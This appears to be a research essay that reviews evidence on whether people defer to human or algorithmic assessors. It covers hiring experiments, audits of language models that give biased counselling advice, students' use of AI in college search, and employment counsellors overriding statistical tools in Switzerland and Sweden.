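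The women who avoided competition also avoided GPT-4o, but they seem to have misjudged it. They expected it to give them 5.9 out of 10 on average, but it gave them 6.2, while it gave men less than 5. The human employers gave men and women nearly the same scores. The statistical evidence that GPT-4o scored these women above the men is borderline, and we don't know whether it favoured women or the women had written better applications.

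### Why the two experiments disagree

In both experiments, men were less willing to apply when a machine would assess them. The results differed only for women, and the most likely explanation is that the American women expected bias from the human assessors and the British women did not.

Women have good reason to expect bias in web development, and fewer women than men finished the interview when they expected a hiring team to assess them. The British women were as willing as the men to let a human assess them, so there was no gender gap for AI to reduce. Irlenbusch and his co-authors also varied whether the assessor would see the applicant's sex. Hiding it should have encouraged women who feared sexist employers. It made no detectable difference, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. If expected bias explains these results, women share the general reluctance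 to be judged by a machine, but expecting bias from a human can outweigh it.

Other research has found similar results. In their review of earlier work, Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Koch-Bayram and three co-authors in which women who had experienced discrimination at work were more favourable to AI assessment. They also cite experiments by Edwin Ip and others in which women were less likely to apply when they learned that the algorithm might be biased, but returned once it had been corrected.

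The experiments differ in other ways too, and these may also have contributed:

- The American applicants heard about only one assessor, whereas the British participants considered all four arrangements and could compare them directly.
- An American who gave up lost the chance of a real job, while a British participant who didn't apply got a guaranteed £4.
- The American experiment took place before the release of ChatGPT. By the time of the British one, many participants had probably used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes.

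Irlenbusch and his co-authors add that applicants may infer something about a real firm from its use of AI. This is possible, but the inference would have to attract women and put off men, and the survey of tech workers found little sign that they drew different conclusions about the job.

The American effect may also be smaller than it looks. Only about 170 of the 726 applicants were women, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in their completion rate runs from about 2 to 34 points. An increase of five points is compatible with the data and would be much easier to reconcile with the British result.

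### When the algorithm discriminates

Women who expect bias from a hiring team may turn to AI because they assume it is impartial, but not every group assumes this. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites a 2018 Pew survey of American adults in which 45% of Black respondents considered algorithms used in finance unfair, compared with 25% of white respondents. For algorithms used in criminal justice, the figures were 61% and 49%. People who have reason to distrust human decisions may therefore distrust machines too, especially if they think the machines were trained on those decisions.

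Sarial-Abi and Giannetti studied how racial minorities, women and older adults respond when a company's algorithm discriminates against their group. They analysed one existing dataset and ran four experiments, in settings that included financial services and hiring. People responded more negatively to the company when they thought the algorithm was sorting people into social categories as a human would.

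They saw the discrimination as human-like when the algorithm had learned from data that didn't represent their group properly, or when it used a stand-in for group membership, such as a postcode in place of race, but not when it relied on statistical facts about the group. They objected more when the method resembled ordinary prejudice, even though the outcome could be equally bad for them in each case.

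The paper's hypotheses compare algorithms with other algorithms, so we can't infer from them whether these people would have preferred a biased human. They do suggest that a machine can lose its advantage with the people who had most to gain from it. If a student learned that her school's AI system had recommended the standard course partly because of her postcode, she might see little difference between it and a prejudiced counsellor.

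### Patients who have faced discrimination

Medicine is closer to counselling than hiring is, because a patient receives a recommendation and decides whether to follow it. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,185 American adults in June and July 2024. Each participant read six scenarios in which a doctor recommended something, such as a colonoscopy, either alone, using a simple risk calculator, or using AI. Participants said whether they trusted the recommendation and how likely they were to follow it, and answered seven questions about discrimination they had experienced in medical settings.

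People who reported more discrimination were less likely to trust a recommendation. The odds of trusting it rather than distrusting it were 17% lower for each additional standard deviation of reported discrimination. For example, if 80% of one group trusted the recommendation and the rest distrusted it, about 77% would trust it in a group that reported one standard deviation more discrimination.

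This figure covers all three kinds of recommendation, including those from a doctor alone, so it doesn't show that people who have faced discrimination distrust AI. Rossi and colleagues didn't test whether the link was stronger for one kind than another. Participants in general trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least, but we can't tell whether those who had faced discrimination felt the same way.

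Participants who reported more discrimination had less trust, but they were about as likely as others to say they would follow the doctor's advice. This was only a stated intention about an imaginary illness, but perhaps people who distrust their doctors still feel they have little choice.

The survey didn't offer a recommendation from AI alone, so it can't show whether these patients would have preferred to do without the doctor. In every scenario, they received the AI's advice through a doctor, and some of them had learned to distrust doctors. A school would create the same problem if it asked counsellors to pass on its AI system's recommendations, because a student who expected her counsellor to underrate her would have to trust him to report the recommendation accurately.

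## School counsellors and AI advice on courses and colleges

The biased counsellor in our example is invented. One team of researchers has twice tested whether real school counsellors in the United States treat students differently by race and sex, and its second study casts doubt on the first.

### Identical transcripts under different names

*Do School Counselors Exhibit Bias in Recommending Students for Advanced Coursework?* (Francis, de Oliveira and Dimmitt, 2019) reports a survey of people at a national education conference. Each participant read six student profiles, rated from 1 to 10 how prepared each student was, and said whether they would recommend the student for Advanced Placement (AP) Calculus, an advanced course that some American high-school students take.

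Two of the profiles had names that suggested no race or sex, and served as a baseline. The other four combined a strong or borderline academic record with strong or borderline behaviour. The researchers randomly gave each of these a name that sounded like a white boy's, a white girl's, a Black boy's or a Black girl's, though some participants saw them without names. Because the names were random, a consistent difference in how participants responded to them would be evidence of bias.

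The researchers analysed responses from the 152 of 286 survey participants who had some experience of high-school counselling. Black girls did worst. They were 20 percentage points less likely to be recommended than an identical student with no name when their record and behaviour were both strong, and participants rated them 1.37 points less prepared. The gap in recommendations was 25 percentage points when both were borderline. A Black girl with the strongest profile had about the same chance of being recommended as an unnamed student with the weakest. White boys were also less likely to be recommended than unnamed students when both their record and behaviour were borderline, by 11 percentage points, perhaps because counsellors expected more of them.

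These effects are very large, but the sample is small. If the ratings were spread evenly, each combination of name and profile had only about 30, so the true effects could be much smaller.

### A larger study without the same result

Francis, de Oliveira and Dimmitt (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, repeated the test on more people. In November and December 2023 they emailed 7,427 addresses of high-school counsellors in 14 states, and 715 counsellors completed the survey. The table shows the difference each kind of name made, apparently compared with transcripts without a name. The last column compares students whom counsellors rated equally prepared.

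| Name on the transcript | Preparedness rating (1–10) | Chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black girl | +0.19 | +5.5 |
| Black boy | +0.13 | +3.7 |
| White girl | +0.04 | +4.3 |
| White boy | +0.08 | +7.5 |

Only the 7.5-point result for white boys was statistically significant at the 5% level. Francis and colleagues conclude that counsellors favour white boys even when other students seem equally prepared, and that hiding names helps no group and can do harm.

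The second conclusion is better supported than the first. White boys were only two points ahead of Black girls, and the estimate for each group has a standard error of about three points. Counsellors also rated Black girls as slightly more prepared, which alone raised their chances by nearly two points. With both effects included, white boys were about one point ahead. These results don't show the heavy penalty for Black girls seen in 2019.

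The first result may have been partly chance, or the people at the conference may have differed from counsellors elsewhere. Fewer than one in ten of the counsellors emailed in 2023 took part, and those who did may be unusually careful about fairness. Counsellors who saw the name Tamika Banks on a transcript may also have guessed what the survey was about. Neither study observed counsellors placing their own students.

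The same researchers registered a trial in 2021 to find out why counsellors might be biased. *Disentangling Sources of Bias* (Francis, de Oliveira and Dimmitt, 2021) describes a plan to show some counsellors an additional maths test score. If counsellors mark students down because they expect less of their group on average, a good individual score should narrow the gap. The researchers also planned to test counsellors' unconscious associations and ask about dislike of particular groups. The 2024 paper probably uses data from this trial, since the dates and the funder match, but no results on the causes of the bias seem to have appeared. The funder J-PAL's account, also titled *Disentangling Sources of Bias*, describes only the aims.

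### Why hiding a name may not help

Hiding students' names could hurt some of them, because a counsellor can use a name to correct for a disadvantage as well as to discriminate. Suppose two students both have a B in algebra, and the counsellor believes that one of them earned it with much less support. She may push that student towards the harder course, but she can't if she doesn't know which student it is. Francis and her co-authors had already warned in 2019 that blind review could hurt disadvantaged students whose counsellors champion them.

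Hiding the student's name also leaves any bias in the rest of the file. If a teacher is too quick to call Black girls disruptive, a counsellor who reads the teacher's comments without a name will take them at face value and pass on the bias. An AI system given the file without the student's race or sex would do the same.

Neither explanation fits the results for white boys, who gained the most from having a name on the transcript. Perhaps counsellors are less willing to recommend a student without a name. If so, nameless transcripts are a poor standard of unbiased treatment. Blind review seems to work in some settings, since the tech recruiters in the experiment by Avery and colleagues stopped rating women lower when they couldn't see names.

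### Language models in the role of a school counsellor

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most thorough audit of AI school counselling. The researchers told six language models to act as a school counsellor with 15 years of experience, and gave them 900 descriptions of students. Each description had 15 versions that differed only in how they referred to the student. One version used only "a student", and the others added a label for race and sex, family income or immigrant background.

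The models gave 243,000 answers to three multiple-choice questions about each student, each on a four-point scale. On one question, the scale ran from going straight into work (1) to attending a good university (4). The researchers measured bias as the difference between the average score with a label and the average score for "a student".

Bias by family income was the largest and most consistent. When the description contained almost nothing except the label, the models scored low-income students 0.59 points below the unlabelled student on plans for after graduation, and affluent students 0.39 points above. On college recommendations, low-income students scored 0.42 points below and affluent students 0.47 above. The gap between the two groups was nearly a full point on a four-point scale for both measures.

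Race had less consistent effects. The models scored Black girls 0.37 points above the unlabelled student on college recommendations, the opposite of what counsellors did in 2019. They also favoured Asian students and gave Hispanic boys lower scores for gifted programmes and extracurricular activities. Adamczyk and his co-authors suggest the developers may have overcorrected for prejudice in training.

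The models were much less biased when they had more information about the student. The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.19 points when the description was vague and 0.07 when it gave figures such as grades and attendance. For the labels about family income and class, it fell from 0.31 with no information to 0.08 with average grades. Some of the remaining 0.07 may be noise, because an average that ignores direction comes out above zero even for a model with no bias. The models seem to have used stereotypes mostly to fill gaps in the student's description.

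The models also differed in how biased they were. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the least biased, with a significant difference for only one of the 14 labels, working-class students. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between rich and poor students. DeepSeek Reasoner kept most of its bias even when it had the student's grades. A school that wants an unbiased adviser therefore needs to test the model it plans to use, and test it again when the developer updates it.

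The audit has some limits as a guide to real counselling. Few students would introduce themselves as "a low-income student", and such a label might reasonably suggest to a model that money is a concern. The audit restricted the models to single-letter replies, which ruled out the questions about grades that a good counsellor would ask. Because every label for sex also included race, the audit doesn't directly compare girls with boys.

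### Advice that differs by sex

A newer audit does make that comparison, though for working adults. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four leading models for advice on negotiating a job offer. The models recommended lower salary targets to women than to otherwise equivalent men. They also told women to give more priority to flexibility and caregiving, and told men to give more priority to pay and promotion. If the student's AI system has a similar tendency, it could recommend advanced maths to her and still steer her away from the best-paid jobs that use maths.

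Earlier audits also found differences. *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations* (2023) reports that ChatGPT recommended different college subjects to students of different races, sexes and family incomes. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) analysed over 25,000 university and course recommendations from three small open models and found that the recommendations often followed gender stereotypes. Both studies tested weaker models than students can use today, but Born and her co-authors' October 2026 result suggests that better models haven't solved the problem.

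The direction of a bias may also depend on the task. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four open models decide on college applications. The models favoured low-income applicants over others with the same academic record, and did so even more when they had to explain their decisions. These were different models from the six that acted as counsellors, so the task may not explain the difference. But one AI system could conceivably discourage a poor student from applying to a college where another would have favoured her application.

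How biased an AI counsellor is also depends on who sets it up. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), researchers had a language model write career essays about male and female students. Under deliberately biased instructions, 74% of the essays recommended a job stereotypical for the student's sex, compared with 35% under neutral instructions. A school that buys a counselling chatbot usually can't see the instructions the company has given the chatbot.

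According to *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), language models overemphasise AI as a field of study and a career. Comparing the advice given to boys and girls would not reveal this bias, because it skews the advice to both in the same way.

### Which of the two is less biased

We can't settle this by comparing the audits with the counsellors' results, because the counsellors saw names and made yes-or-no recommendations for one course, while the models saw explicit labels and chose from four options on many topics. Adamczyk and colleagues compared their models with published research on people, mostly teachers, who had judged other students. No study seems to have given the same students' files to both counsellors and an AI system.

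Such a study would be fairly cheap. Francis and colleagues have published the data from their 2023 survey, so anyone who had the transcripts could give them to a language model under the same names and compare its results with the counsellors'. The AI might not do much better. If counsellors treat white boys and Black girls as similarly as the survey suggests, they show little bias of that kind for an AI to reduce.

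Shackleford (2026), in *The Power of One*, a paper for the advocacy group All4Ed, argues that humans have the advantage because a counsellor can work actively against bias, while an AI system may repeat the inequalities in its historical data. She offers no data of her own for either claim. The 2023 survey fits the first, since Black girls did no worse with a name than without one. The audit supports the second for low-income students but not for Black girls, whom the models rated higher than the unlabelled student on college recommendations.

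### What students do

Students are already using AI for these decisions. EAB's *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of 5,095 high-school students across the United States. EAB is a consulting firm that sells services to colleges, including help making their websites easy for AI tools to find, so it benefits if colleges believe AI has a lot of influence on students.

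The share of students who used AI to look for colleges rose from 26% in the spring of 2025 to 46% by the end of the year. Only 7% named AI among their one or two most trusted sources, up from 3%. When students wanted information about a particular college, 7% turned first to AI tools and 14% to people at their school, such as teachers and counsellors.

The survey also found that 18% dropped a college from their list because of AI search results. This is probably 18% of the students who used AI, since 56% said AI had made their search easier and only 46% of all students had used it. If so, about 8% of all students dropped a college. They weren't necessarily deferring to AI, since a student might drop a college after learning what it costs. The survey also didn't ask whether a counsellor had recommended the college.

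Students' trust in AI is a poor guide to whether they use it. Those who don't trust it may still ask it because it is free and always available, and then check the answer. One student asked it to compare two colleges and found that most of its answer was correct.

Students of colour had fewer negative feelings about AI than white students. EAB suggests this is because they already rely more on digital sources. It could also be because they expect less from their counsellors, as with the women who preferred AI to a hiring team, but the survey had no questions about bias.

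The risk of bias also depends on what students ask. Some gave the AI their grades and test scores and asked which colleges would admit them. One asked it to recommend colleges based on the information it already had about them. If it had more information about the student's background than about their grades, this would be close to the condition in which Adamczyk and his co-authors found the most bias. An EAB executive told Education Week (2026) that the quality of AI advice depends on the question, and that giving it more weight than advice from family or a school counsellor could go wrong. The first point is well supported, but the second assumes that the counsellor's advice is better, which nobody has tested.

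### Whether students prefer a human answer

Lee and Esposito (2026), in *College students' perceptual biases towards generative AI (GAI) and human mentors*, asked 147 college students to rate answers to social, personal and academic questions and guess whether each came from ChatGPT or a faculty mentor. Students rated an answer as more helpful and caring when they thought a human had written it, whoever the real author was, and they were more willing to go back to its author.

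Lee and Esposito see this as a bias towards humans. Students may also have liked an answer first and then concluded that a human wrote it. Logg and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants who the author was. Still, students were worse at spotting ChatGPT's answers to personal questions than its answers to other questions, so its advice can evidently pass for a human's on the topics where one would most expect it to sound impersonal.

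Students can become attached to a counsellor even when they know it is a machine. The Markup's *AI Chatbots Can Cushion the High School Counselor Shortage* (2025) describes Ivy, a free AI counsellor that millions of students have used on CollegeVine's website. The company's co-founder had seen students thank Ivy and call it their best friend. This is an anecdote from someone with a product to promote, but it suggests that some students don't find a chatbot impersonal.

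Many students can't choose between a counsellor's advice and an AI system's because they can't see a counsellor. The Markup reports that almost a quarter of American schools had no counsellor in 2021–22. At one Californian school, the keenest users of a counselling chatbot were younger students who couldn't get appointments because the counsellors were busy with those about to graduate.

Using the chatbot also has a drawback unrelated to bias. Julia Freeland Fisher, who studies education at the Clayton Christensen Institute, told the Markup that students who consult bots miss the chance to meet people who might later help them find a job. The foundation behind the Californian school's chatbot planned to retire it and look for ways to help students build such connections through technology. It might therefore be sensible for a student to keep seeing a counsellor even if she has learned to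 discount the counsellor's advice on courses.

### What counsellors think of an AI adviser

If a school gives the AI system's advice to its counsellors first, the counsellors' attitude to it matters as much as the student's. College Guidance Network (2026) surveyed 1,606 school counsellors and found that 24% fully supported adopting an AI adviser. Of those supporters, 67% expected AI tools to increase their workload, so only about 8% of the counsellors surveyed fully supported an AI adviser without expecting more work.

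The company attributes the extra work to checking the AI's advice. It has an interest in this explanation because it sells an AI counsellor called EVA, which it promotes as trustworthy enough not to need constant checking. Counsellors may have other reasons to avoid relying on AI, such as worry about their jobs or about students who need more than information.

Checking the AI's recommendations could still be a burden. The company estimates that the average counsellor has about one hour a year for individual guidance with each student. A counsellor with so little time could accept the recommendations without reading them, and so pass on any bias against low-income students. Or he could check only the ones that surprise him. If he underrates girls, the recommendation that our student take advanced maths would surprise him, and he would be most likely to overrule the system where it was less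 biased than he is. Researchers have counted how often employment counsellors override an algorithm, but nobody seems to have done so for school counsellors.

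## Employment counsellors given an algorithm's recommendation

School counsellors are only starting to receive recommendations from AI systems, but some employment counsellors have worked with algorithms since the 1990s. In 2019, the OECD counted about a third of its member countries using a statistical tool to sort unemployed people by how much help they need. Usually a counsellor sees the tool's forecast or recommendation and then decides, partly because the law often requires a person to make the final decision. The jobseeker may never learn what the tool recommended, so the recommendation affects them only if the counsellor defers to it. The counsellor's decision is also harder to ignore than a school counsellor's advice about a maths course, because a jobseeker who refuses a programme can lose benefits.

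The tools in this section are statistical models fitted to administrative records, and none of them is a chatbot.

### A recommendation that counsellors ignored

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2007) describes a Swiss government trial of a system that compared labour-market programmes for each jobseeker. The trial took place in 21 employment offices in 2005. The system used the records of 460,442 earlier jobseekers to estimate how many of the next 12 months a person would spend in a stable job after each type of programme. A job counted as stable if it lasted at least three months.

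In a sample prediction, the jobseeker could expect 6.7 months of work with no programme for now, 6.1 after computer training and 2.7 after a job-search course. The screen marked the best options green and the worst red. Waiting and computer training were both green because the difference between them was too small to be statistically reliable. A counsellor who liked to start everyone on a job-search course would have seen that this person might work four months less after the course than with no programme for now.

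The researchers randomly gave 146 counsellors access to the system and left 137 without it. They also calculated predictions for the second group's jobseekers without showing the predictions to anyone, so they knew how often counsellors would agree with the system by coincidence. In both groups, 12% of jobseekers got the system's top recommendation within 90 days, and 29% got one of the options it marked as best.

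Counsellors opened the predictions for only 37% of the jobseekers they could have checked, and 21 counsellors never opened any. Comparing counsellors who looked with those who didn't would be misleading, since those who looked were probably keener on the system to begin with. To estimate whether looking changed decisions, Behncke and colleagues instead took the difference between the two random groups and attributed all of it to the jobseekers whose predictions had been opened. A difference of one percentage point between the groups would have meant an effect of about 2.7 points (1 / 0.37) among those jobseekers. But there was almost no difference between the groups, so looking at the predictions doesn't seem to have changed the decisions.

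The system's recommendations differed clearly from what the control group chose, so the counsellors weren't simply reaching the same conclusions on their own. Behncke and colleagues think the counsellors either trusted their own judgement more or saw the system as a threat to their independence. Some may also have had other aims for their clients. According to J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, some counsellors tried to get people into work quickly and others tried to find them a good match. However, earlier Swiss research had found that counsellors were no better than chance at choosing the programmes that would get people into work, so their confidence in their own judgement seems misplaced.

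We don't know whether the system's advice was good, because too few counsellors followed it. The trial also didn't measure whether the system or the counsellors were biased against any group.

Behncke and colleagues conclude that counsellors need either rewards for following such a system or less freedom to ignore it. Counsellors with less freedom may feel like a computer's subordinates and lose motivation, and they may also resist the system. Canada built a similar system in the 1990s but abandoned it before use, partly because front-line staff feared for their jobs. In the United States, states automatically refer people to services in order of their predicted risk of using up their benefits. A randomised study in Kentucky found that people subject to this system claimed benefits for 2.2 fewer weeks. This shows that compulsory referral can have an effect, but not that the algorithm chose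 the right people.

### A forecast that moved effort the wrong way

Eight years later, the Swiss canton of Fribourg gave counsellors a forecast instead of a recommendation. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses this experiment using data from October 2013 to February 2014. The algorithm predicted how many days each new jobseeker would be unemployed, and the canton hoped that counsellors would give more help to people with long forecasts. The 86 counsellors saw the forecast for a random half of their 3,183 jobseekers, which allowed Arni and Körtner to compare how the same counsellors treated people with and without a visible forecast.

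The counsellors resisted this system too. The algorithm needed their answers to a questionnaire about each jobseeker, which they largely refused to fill in until their supervisors made it almost compulsory.

The forecasts changed counsellors' beliefs only slightly, and mainly when the forecasts were short. About three months after the first meeting, counsellors gave a new estimate for 1,174 of the jobseekers. Most of the change in their estimates also occurred without a forecast, presumably because the counsellors had got to know the jobseekers.

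The change in behaviour was the reverse of what the canton wanted. Counsellors became more likely to hold a second meeting within 30 days with the people who needed help least, those whose forecast was 90 days or less, but did no more for people with long forecasts. They hardly changed their use of programmes or sanctions, or the number of applications they required. The extra meetings may well have helped, since people with short forecasts found work sooner than similar people in the control group and earned about as much afterwards.

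Arni and Körtner propose that counsellors were trying to avoid blame, because the evidence didn't fit another possible explanation, cream-skimming. This is economists' term for preferring easy clients, who make a counsellor's results look good. If counsellors were doing this, they should also have held more early meetings with people they themselves expected to find work quickly, even without a forecast, but they didn't.

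In one model, a supervisor usually can't tell whether someone stayed unemployed because the case was hard or because the counsellor did too little. If the supervisor can see an algorithm's forecast, the counsellor can no longer use a hard case as an excuse. For example, if the algorithm predicted 60 days of unemployment and the person is still unemployed after 150, the counsellor has to explain the difference.

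Suppose the counsellor expects a jobseeker to be unemployed for *b* days without extra help, and that effort *e*, between 0 and 1, cuts this to *b*(1 − *e*). The supervisor tolerates a duration of up to *κp* days, where *p* is the algorithm's forecast and *κ* is how lenient the supervisor is. To stay within this limit, the counsellor needs an effort of at least

*e* = 1 − *κp* / *b*

If *κ* is 1 and the counsellor expects 100 days, a forecast of 95 days requires an effort of 0.05, a forecast of 80 requires 0.20, and a forecast of 150 requires none. A shorter forecast therefore puts more pressure on the counsellor to act, while a long one protects her from blame even if she does nothing extra.

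The model then adds luck, because a counsellor can't control exactly when someone finds a job. Effort now only reduces the risk of exceeding the limit, and reduces it most when the expected duration is already close to the limit. If the algorithm predicts 80 days and the counsellor expects 300, she will probably exceed the limit whatever she does, so she has little reason to try. The model therefore predicts the most extra effort where the algorithm's and the counsellor's predictions are both short. This is where Arni and Körtner found the largest increase in meetings.

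The model fits the results well, but it explains results Arni and Körtner already had, and nobody measured whether counsellors feared blame. It also assumes that supervisors looked at the forecasts when they judged counsellors' work. This is plausible because in an earlier Swiss survey, 23% of counsellors had written performance targets and another 57% discussed their results informally with a supervisor. But counsellors may also have thought that people close to finding work would benefit most from one more meeting. Arni and Körtner acknowledge that they have no data on whom the counsellors thought they could help.

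If they are right about blame, it matters whether a tool gives a forecast or a recommendation. They cite Alex Albright's research on American bail decisions, in which judges could follow an algorithm's recommendation partly because it protected them if things went wrong. Counsellors at a school might therefore defer more to an AI system that gives "recommend advanced maths" than to one that gives "80% chance of passing", because a counsellor who follows the recommendation can point to it if the student fails.

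In Fribourg, however, counsellors had little reason to defer to the algorithm. Its forecasts explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the counsellors' own estimates, though also poor, explained 3.3%. When an algorithm is this inaccurate, it is good that counsellors don't fully believe it, and the risk that they follow wrong scores is more serious than the risk that they ignore the algorithm.

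### Comparing counsellors with the algorithm in Sweden

To find out whether counsellors are right to override an algorithm, we need to know what would have happened if they hadn't. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) estimates this for the Swedish Public Employment Service, using 130,705 decisions that 892 counsellors made in 2022.

The Swedish algorithm used 26 facts about each person, including age, sex, education, country of birth and characteristics of their postcode, to predict whether they would find work within six months. It recommended a programme, such as job coaching, training or a language course, for people with low scores, and an independent job search for everyone else. Counsellors saw the recommendation but not the score. By the service's own assessment, the algorithm classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

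The comparison is possible because jobseekers are matched with counsellors almost at random, which economists call as-if random assignment. People who register online choose a free time slot without knowing which counsellor they will meet, and the counsellors rotate through all the slots. Rambjer checked that jobseekers' characteristics, such as education and country of birth, were almost unrelated to how their counsellor usually decided. If one counsellor's clients do better than another's, the counsellors' decisions are the likely reason.

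The selective labels problem remains. The algorithm predicts who will find work without a programme, but we can observe this only for people who weren't sent to one. If a counsellor sends Anna to a course and she starts a job in May, we can't tell whether she would have found it anyway. Excluding people like Anna doesn't solve the problem, because counsellors chose who went on a programme and who didn't, perhaps for unrecorded reasons such as motivation.

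Rambjer's solution relies on some counsellors sending far more people to programmes than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that when counsellors leave 80% of their clients to search alone, 58% of those left alone find work, and that when counsellors leave 90%, 57% do. Extending a straight line through these points to 100% gives 56%, an estimate of how many people would find work if nobody went to a programme. Rambjer then repeats the calculation using only people whom the algorithm would have left to search alone. This estimates how many of them would have found work without a programme, including those whom counsellors actually sent to one. The method assumes that the line stays straight, but it doesn't have to extend far, because the real counsellors left between 71% and 97% of their clients to search alone.

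The study's conditional employment rate is the share of people searching alone who find full-time work within six months. For a given number of programme places, a higher rate means the counsellor or algorithm was better at identifying people who could manage without help. The counsellors' rate was 1.3 percentage points below the algorithm's, and only 20% of counsellors beat the algorithm. The algorithm was only 1.8 points better than choosing people at random, so the counsellors' overrides lost most of a small advantage.

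The service's managers also lost some of the algorithm's advantage over chance by making the cut-off for a programme depend on how long someone had been unemployed. Without this rule, the algorithm would have been 2.8 points better than chance.

The overrides also seem to have reduced employment in the short run. Counsellors overrode the recommendation in 13.5% of cases on average. Compared with never overriding, this reduced the share of all jobseekers who found full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. The estimate for 12 months was about half as large and could be due to chance.

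### Which of the two was biased

Although the results so far seem to favour deferring to the algorithm, Rambjer also found that it recommended programmes to immigrants far more often than to people born in Sweden, and that the counsellors nearly closed this gap. The last column of the table, which I calculated from her figures, shows what would have happened if counsellors had overridden each type of recommendation equally often in every group.

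| Group | Algorithm recommended a programme | Counsellors sent to a programme | If counsellors had overridden every group equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natives | 6.6% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% | 12.4% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% | 12.9% |

Immigrants find work less easily than natives, so one would expect them to get more programmes. By Rambjer's standard, if immigrants' average chance of finding work without help is 20% lower than natives', they should be 25% more likely to get a programme. The algorithm was about 140% more likely to recommend one to immigrants than to natives. After adjusting for the real difference in their chances, she estimates a bias of about 7 percentage points in immigrants' favour.

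Participants in the earlier experiments often read that a program ignored demographic characteristics. The Swedish algorithm instead used a person's country of birth and the share of foreign citizens in their postcode, which contradicts the assumption that the machine is the less biased adviser.

However, I think the evidence of bias is weaker than it looks, because Rambjer's standard compares average chances, whereas programmes go to the people with the lowest chances. A modest difference between two groups' averages can produce a large difference in the share of each group with very low chances. Suppose natives' chances of finding work average 58% and immigrants' 48%, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 19 points. If programmes go to everyone with a chance below 29%, about 6% of natives and 16% of immigrants will get one. These figures are invented, but they show that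 a perfectly accurate algorithm with one cut-off for everyone could produce almost the same gap as the Swedish one.

Whether a programme is good for the jobseeker is also debatable. Coaching helps some people, but a course takes time away from looking for work, and people who refuse one can lose their benefits. An immigrant who could have found a job alone might reasonably object if the algorithm prioritised them for a programme.

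The counsellors may not have been trying to correct anything, either, because frequent overrides bring groups closer together even when the person making them pays no attention to fairness. The counsellors overrode 9.3% of the recommendations to search alone and 53.7% of the recommendations of a programme. (Some of the programme overrides may have been delays, because Rambjer often had to infer the decision from whether a person started a programme within three months.) As the table shows, if the counsellors had applied these rates without regard to country of birth, the gap between immigrants and natives would still have shrunk from 9.5 points to 3.6, close to the actual 2.6.

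This doesn't explain the results for men and women. If counsellors had overridden the algorithm equally often for both, they would have sent slightly more women than men to programmes, but they sent more men. Rambjer describes this as a bias against women that the counsellors introduced. The counsellors therefore look less biased than the algorithm by country of birth and more biased by sex.

Natives whose counsellors overrode the algorithm at the average rate were about 1.6 percentage points less likely to find full-time work within six months than if their counsellors had never overridden it. For immigrants, Rambjer estimated a drop of about 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. She concludes that the counsellors made access to programmes fairer but reduced natives' employment. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance, though. She also compared counsellors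 by how often they overrode in general, so we can't tell whether the overrides that narrowed the gap in access were the ones that reduced employment.

### Aims that the algorithm does not have

Counsellors might reply that they had a different aim. The algorithm ranks people by their risk of staying unemployed, but those at most risk aren't always the ones who gain most from a programme. Fredriksson and Rambjer treat the choice between these two groups as the basic trade-off in their project description, *Prediction versus discretion* (which has the same title as Rambjer's paper). They point out that counsellors may prioritise either group and may have information that isn't available to the algorithm.

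Suppose a programme has one place. Erik has a 20% chance of finding work without it and a 22% chance with it. Maria has a 50% chance without it and a 65% chance with it. The algorithm would recommend Erik, whose need is greater, but a counsellor who wants as many people as possible in work would choose Maria.

Rambjer's model combines the two aims in one score:

score = α × risk of staying unemployed + (1 − α) × gain from the programme

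Here α is the weight on need. Erik's score is 0.80α + 0.02(1 − α) and Maria's is 0.50α + 0.15(1 − α), so Erik comes first only if α is above about 0.3. Ranking people by risk gives the right order for every α between 0 and 1 only if people at higher risk always gain more, which is unlikely to be true of everyone.

This is a good defence of discretion in principle, but the results give it only limited support. If counsellors had been good at finding people like Maria, their overrides should have raised employment, but they reduced it within six months. Rambjer suggests counsellors may have been trying to choose people who would benefit, but were bad at predicting who would. But training can take more than a year to raise employment, and her data cover too short a period to rule out a later benefit.

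Counsellors look better when judged by the reasons they gave for their decisions. The service required them to record why they overrode a recommendation of job-search help. The most common reason for letting someone search alone was that the person already had some work or was about to start a job. These 1,164 people were 23.5 percentage points more likely to find full-time work within six months than the average jobseeker would have been without a programme. Another 502 searched alone because their counsellor thought they had good prospects. By the same comparison, they were 6.8 points more likely to find full-time work. A counsellor who learns in a meeting that someone has signed a contract should override a recommendation made without that information.

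In 195 cases, the jobseeker had turned down the help and the counsellor accepted this. These people were 32 percentage points less likely to find work. This doesn't show that the programme would have helped them, and it is hard to call the counsellor's decision an error, since the service instructs counsellors to consider what jobseekers want. But a counsellor who accepts every refusal will score worse than the algorithm on any measure based on employment.

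The counsellors who outperformed the algorithm overrode it less often than the others did. The two groups had similar experience and pay.

### Showing counsellors the algorithm's reasons

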